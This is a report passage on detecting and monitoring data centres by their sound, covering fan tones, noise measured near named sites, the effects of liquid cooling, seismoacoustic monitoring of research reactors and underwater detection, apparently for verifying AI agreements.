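Acoustics consultants found a 118 Hz tone in broadcast audio from the Atlas Power data centre near Williston, North Dakota. Using the standard speeds of electric motors, they inferred that it came from a six-blade fan turning at about 1,180 revolutions per minute, which would produce a tone at 6 × 1,180 / 60 = 118 Hz.

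Their answer is plausible, but a four-blade fan at 1,770 revolutions per minute, another common motor speed on a 60 Hz grid, would also produce 118 Hz. A weaker tone from the motor's own rotation could distinguish the two cases, since it would be at about 20 Hz in the first and 30 Hz in the second. Eaton, Cárdenas and colleagues (2022), in *An algorithmic approach to predicting mechanical draft cooling tower fan speeds*, used both kinds of tone to calculate the speeds of several fans running at once at two research reactors. The results agreed well with the true speeds, although the researchers first had to identify the gearbox ratio by hand.

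Fan speed is a clue to how much heat a site is removing. According to *TM S-805-4/AFJMAN 32-1090*, a US military engineering manual, a cooling-tower fan at half speed provides about two-thirds of its full cooling and is 8 to 10 dB quieter. The frequency of its tone also halves, from 118 to 59 Hz in the North Dakota example. But fans also speed up in hot weather, so an inspector would need to account for the outdoor temperature.

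A fan's tone can't be used to identify what the fan is cooling, because the same fan would sound the same at a hospital or a refinery. Data centres don't have a common frequency either. Bray and Dominici report a tone between 630 and 1,000 Hz at a site in Chandler, Arizona, and one near 140 Hz at Amazon's data centres beside the Great Oak housing development in Virginia. After Amazon partly dealt with the noise at Great Oak, the strongest peaks were between 70 and 130 Hz. Changing the fans can therefore change a site's acoustic signature even if every chip inside stays the same.

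### Noise levels around real sites

Good sound measurements of AI data centres are scarce. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed study that measured a large data centre with calibrated precision instruments and published a spectrum. Around xAI's Colossus complex in Memphis and neighbouring Southaven, a mayor measured 39 to 70 dB(A), and journalists making spot checks measured 42 to 65 dB(A).

Some of that noise comes from a gas-turbine power plant rather than from cooling. In a report described by Scientific American, an acoustics firm estimated that low-frequency noise from the turbines could be 4 to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb. By the usual rule that each extra 10 dB sounds twice as loud, the difference is 20 to 40 dB, enough to drown out many fans.

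A noise can be hard to trace even when everyone suspects the same building. An AI data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, has about 57,000 H100-equivalents and 50 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI (2026). The county issued a notice of violation for night-time noise above 50 dB, according to a lawsuit reported by Government Technology. The developers attributed the noise to construction. In 6abc's *Residents raise concerns about humming noise near South Jersey data center*, the county health department said it had measured the sound several times but was still trying to confirm its source.

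The most careful attempt to separate a data centre's sound from other noise was made at Great Oak. For *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring*, Nelson (2025) placed meters near homes for several days in April 2025. He could not distinguish the data centre from traffic by ear or with a single measurement. He then compared two streets, treating one as a record of traffic alone. On the other, he estimated that the data centre added 2 to 4 dB at low frequencies. Two sources of equal power produce an increase of 3 dB over one alone, so the data centre contributed roughly as much low-frequency sound power there as the traffic.

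Nelson also found a steady 55 Hz tone of about 51 dB at every location. A narrow tone like this can stand out in a spectrum even when it adds little to the total noise, so a spectrum is much more useful than a decibel reading. However, other sources can produce similar tones. A stronger tone at 90 Hz, within the range previously recorded from the data centre, appeared before dawn on weekdays, and Nelson was told it came from a train yard.

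Bitcoin mines are about as loud as AI data centres. At a mine near Granbury, Texas, a county-funded study measured about 60 dB close to the site and 35 to 53 dB in neighbourhoods within a mile (1.6 km), according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The company that took the measurements, in October 2024, could not confirm that the mine was operating normally. Residents' own meters gave readings just below 85 dB. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of 40 to 59 dB for communities near data centres, so an inspector could not tell the two kinds of site apart by loudness.

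Small sites may be too quiet to notice. Epsilon Associates' *Reference Sound Level Report* (2026) covers 24 hours at an ordinary data centre in Conyers, Georgia, that was drawing 120 kW, a little more than 100 H100-equivalents would. Engineers placed three calibrated meters roughly 75, 145 and 200 m away. The cooling equipment was essentially inaudible at all three, although two diesel generators were clearly audible when staff tested them. The meters also recorded a prominent 4,000 Hz tone at night, which probably came from amphibians in a nearby pond. A container packed with accelerators might be louder, because the Georgia site had cooling equipment for a much larger load and was barely using it.

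### How liquid cooling changes the noise

Liquid cooling removes some of the fans. In immersion cooling, the servers sit in a bath of liquid and need no fans of their own. Direct-to-chip cooling pumps liquid through plates attached to the chips, which reduces or eliminates the need for server fans. Manufacturers and trade publications report that liquid cooling lowers the noise inside a hall from 85–95 dB(A) to 65–75 dB(A).

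Removing the heat from the building still usually requires outdoor fans, but fewer of them. Bray and Dominici estimate a difference of 15 to 30 dB between the noisiest air-cooled equipment and designs that remove most of the large fans. In open air, where sound falls by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance, that difference would cut the detection range by a factor of about 6 to 30. But the estimate comes from the ratings of individual machines, and nobody has compared whole sites.

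A partial conversion makes much less difference. For the kind of fan common in cooling towers, the total sound output is roughly

L = 95 + 10 × log₁₀(fan power in horsepower) decibels

so halving the fan power lowers the noise by only 3 dB. The company that owns the Granbury mine says it replaced 67% of its cooling fans with immersion cooling. If the fans were all alike, that would lower their noise by about 5 dB, which may help explain why residents told The Texas Tribune that the change had done little. The Granbury case also shows that immersion cooling is not a sign of AI, since bitcoin miners use it too.

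### A reactor that researchers monitored by its cooling noise

The best evidence that cooling noise can reveal a site's activity comes from the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. This 85 MW research reactor has to get rid of about as much heat as 85,000 H100-equivalents. It runs at full power for about three and a half weeks at a time, then shuts down for maintenance.

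*The local seismoacoustic wavefield of a research nuclear reactor* (2020) describes 60 days of sound and ground vibration recordings from a single station inside the reactor's fence. As the reactor approached full power, a 21.4 Hz tone and several harmonics appeared.

*Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor Using Seismoacoustic Signatures* (2022) trained a program to recognise a reactor's operating state from ground vibration and sound recorded at a station about 50 m away. The program distinguished on from off with 98% accuracy. Accuracy was lower, but at least 66%, for recognising a start-up or shutdown and for distinguishing five power levels. Ground vibration was more informative than sound. Chengping Chai, who led the study, said in the Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* (2022) that the sensors were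 picking up vibration and sound from equipment such as the cooling tower's fans and pumps.

Other experiments at Oak Ridge tested how far these signals travel and how stable they are:

- For *Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps* (2021), researchers studied three pumps and four fans in targeted tests. The vibration from the pumps was clear at every seismic station, up to 120 m away. The same fan at the same speed looked quite different from one station to another.
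- Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor*, used smartphones 69, 101 and 914 m from the cooling towers. The main tone stayed between 21.14 and 21.40 Hz over four operating cycles. When noise obscured the recordings, adding up the energy at this frequency and its harmonics made the reactor easier to recognise. The farthest phone was on a ridge overlooking the reactor, which is a favourable place to listen.

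In *Analysis of Seismoacoustic Data for the Operational Status of Two Nuclear Reactors*, Chai, Marcillo and Maceira (2023) used a method that sorts recordings into two groups without labelled examples. At Oak Ridge, the groups matched the reactor's on and off periods with over 99% accuracy. The second reactor, the 105 MW Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, was a harder test. At one station beside it, accuracy was 96.7% for the on periods and 98.7% for the off periods.

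But the patterns differed between sites. When the reactor was on, ground vibration was stronger at Oak Ridge, while vibration between 5 and 50 Hz was weaker at the Idaho station. An inspector who assumed that more vibration meant more activity would have mistaken on for off in the Idaho recordings. The sorting method avoids this mistake because it only separates recordings into two distinct states, but someone who knows the site then has to identify which state is which. Oak Ridge's pattern also changed when staff replaced a noisy pump that had been recognisable in the recordings.

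Reference recordings can help. *Compendium of HFIR and REDC Infrasound and Low-Frequency Acoustic Emissions* (Cárdenas, Watson and colleagues, 2018) catalogues the sounds of a diesel generator, cranes, doors, pumps and air conditioning at Oak Ridge, mostly recorded while staff operated the equipment for that purpose. An inspector could make a similar catalogue at a declared data centre.

Microphones or vibration sensors near the cooling equipment could help check that a site has obeyed an order to shut down. Checking a site that stays in use would be harder. The reactor alternates between full power and a complete stop, whereas a data centre may run for years without stopping, and weather can change its fan speeds as much as workload does. The method that worked at both reactors averaged recordings over as much as an hour and struggled with five-minute averages at Oak Ridge, so it is far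 too slow to follow training steps.

### Whine from the card

Whine from coils and capacitors is more directly related to the computation than fan noise is, because these parts vibrate slightly as the current through them changes. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the signal characteristic of AI work in an H200's supply current lies below about 20 kHz. This is also about the upper limit of human hearing, so an ordinary microphone might pick up some of the same patterns.

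No published experiment appears to have identified an AI workload by sound, on a data-centre accelerator or any other GPU, so the range of this method is unknown. However, *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, cites work that used sound to extract encryption keys and detect what is on a screen.

Server fans would be the main obstacle to recording a card's faint whine in a data hall. At 90 dB(A), their noise would very likely drown it out unless the microphone were almost touching the card. Liquid cooling could make the whine easier to record by removing most of that noise, although hundreds of neighbouring cards would still be whining at the same time.

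### Listening under water

Sound travels much farther in water than in air, which matters if a country tries to hide a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates what could be detected from a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site would use 150 to 200 MW and consist of 75 to 100 sealed containers, or pods, about 35 m down. All the figures are calculations, because nobody has built such a site.

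The study estimates noise from the hum of the transformers, which every design supplied with alternating current would need, rather than from pumps. Pods filled with gas would also have fans. The study converts the published noise of transformers in air to an underwater level, allows for losses in the pod's wall and adds together the noise from all the pods. The total is between 127 and 147 dB at 1 m. Underwater decibels use a different reference pressure, so these figures are not comparable with those for sound in air.

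In shallow water, sound spreads partly along the layer between the surface and the seabed, and the level at a distance of r metres is approximately

received level = source level − 15 × log₁₀(r)

The study assumes that a sensor could detect the hum at levels as low as 75 dB. A source of 127 dB would then be detectable from about 3 km and one of 147 dB from about 60 km. Because the seabed absorbs more sound over long distances, the study uses a working range of 5 to 20 km.

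This range is very uncertain. The study's stated error for the source level is 15 dB in either direction, enough to change the range by a factor of ten in this formula. The background noise figure also comes from a deep-water site, although coastal waters are generally noisier. Background noise 10 dB higher would shrink the range by a factor of between four and five.

Hydrophones (underwater microphones) could record the hum, as could sonobuoys, floating listening devices that send their recordings by radio for up to eight hours. Some sonobuoys can measure the direction of a sound, so two could locate its source. The US Navy's long-range hydrophone network would be much less useful, because it relies on a layer of deep water that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, and the pods would be in shallow water near the coast.

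Heat would be harder to detect than sound. If a current moving at v metres per second carries the warm water away through a layer w metres wide and h metres deep, the temperature rises by

ΔT = P / (C × v × w × h)

where P is the heat in watts and C is about 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree. For 200 MW in a layer 100 m wide and 10 m deep, a current of 0.17 m/s keeps the rise to 0.3 °C. Natural variation in sea-surface temperature is typically 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier oceans, and coastal currents are usually faster than this. In a lake with almost no current, the study calculates a rise of 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which a thermal satellite might detect.

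Under water, as on land, other machinery can sound like a data centre. Ships' generators, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations all hum at or near 100 or 120 Hz. The study estimates a single offshore wind turbine at about 156 dB, louder than its highest estimate for the whole data centre. A steady hum from a place with no declared installation would be suspicious, but an inspector would probably need to image the seabed with sonar to find out what was there.
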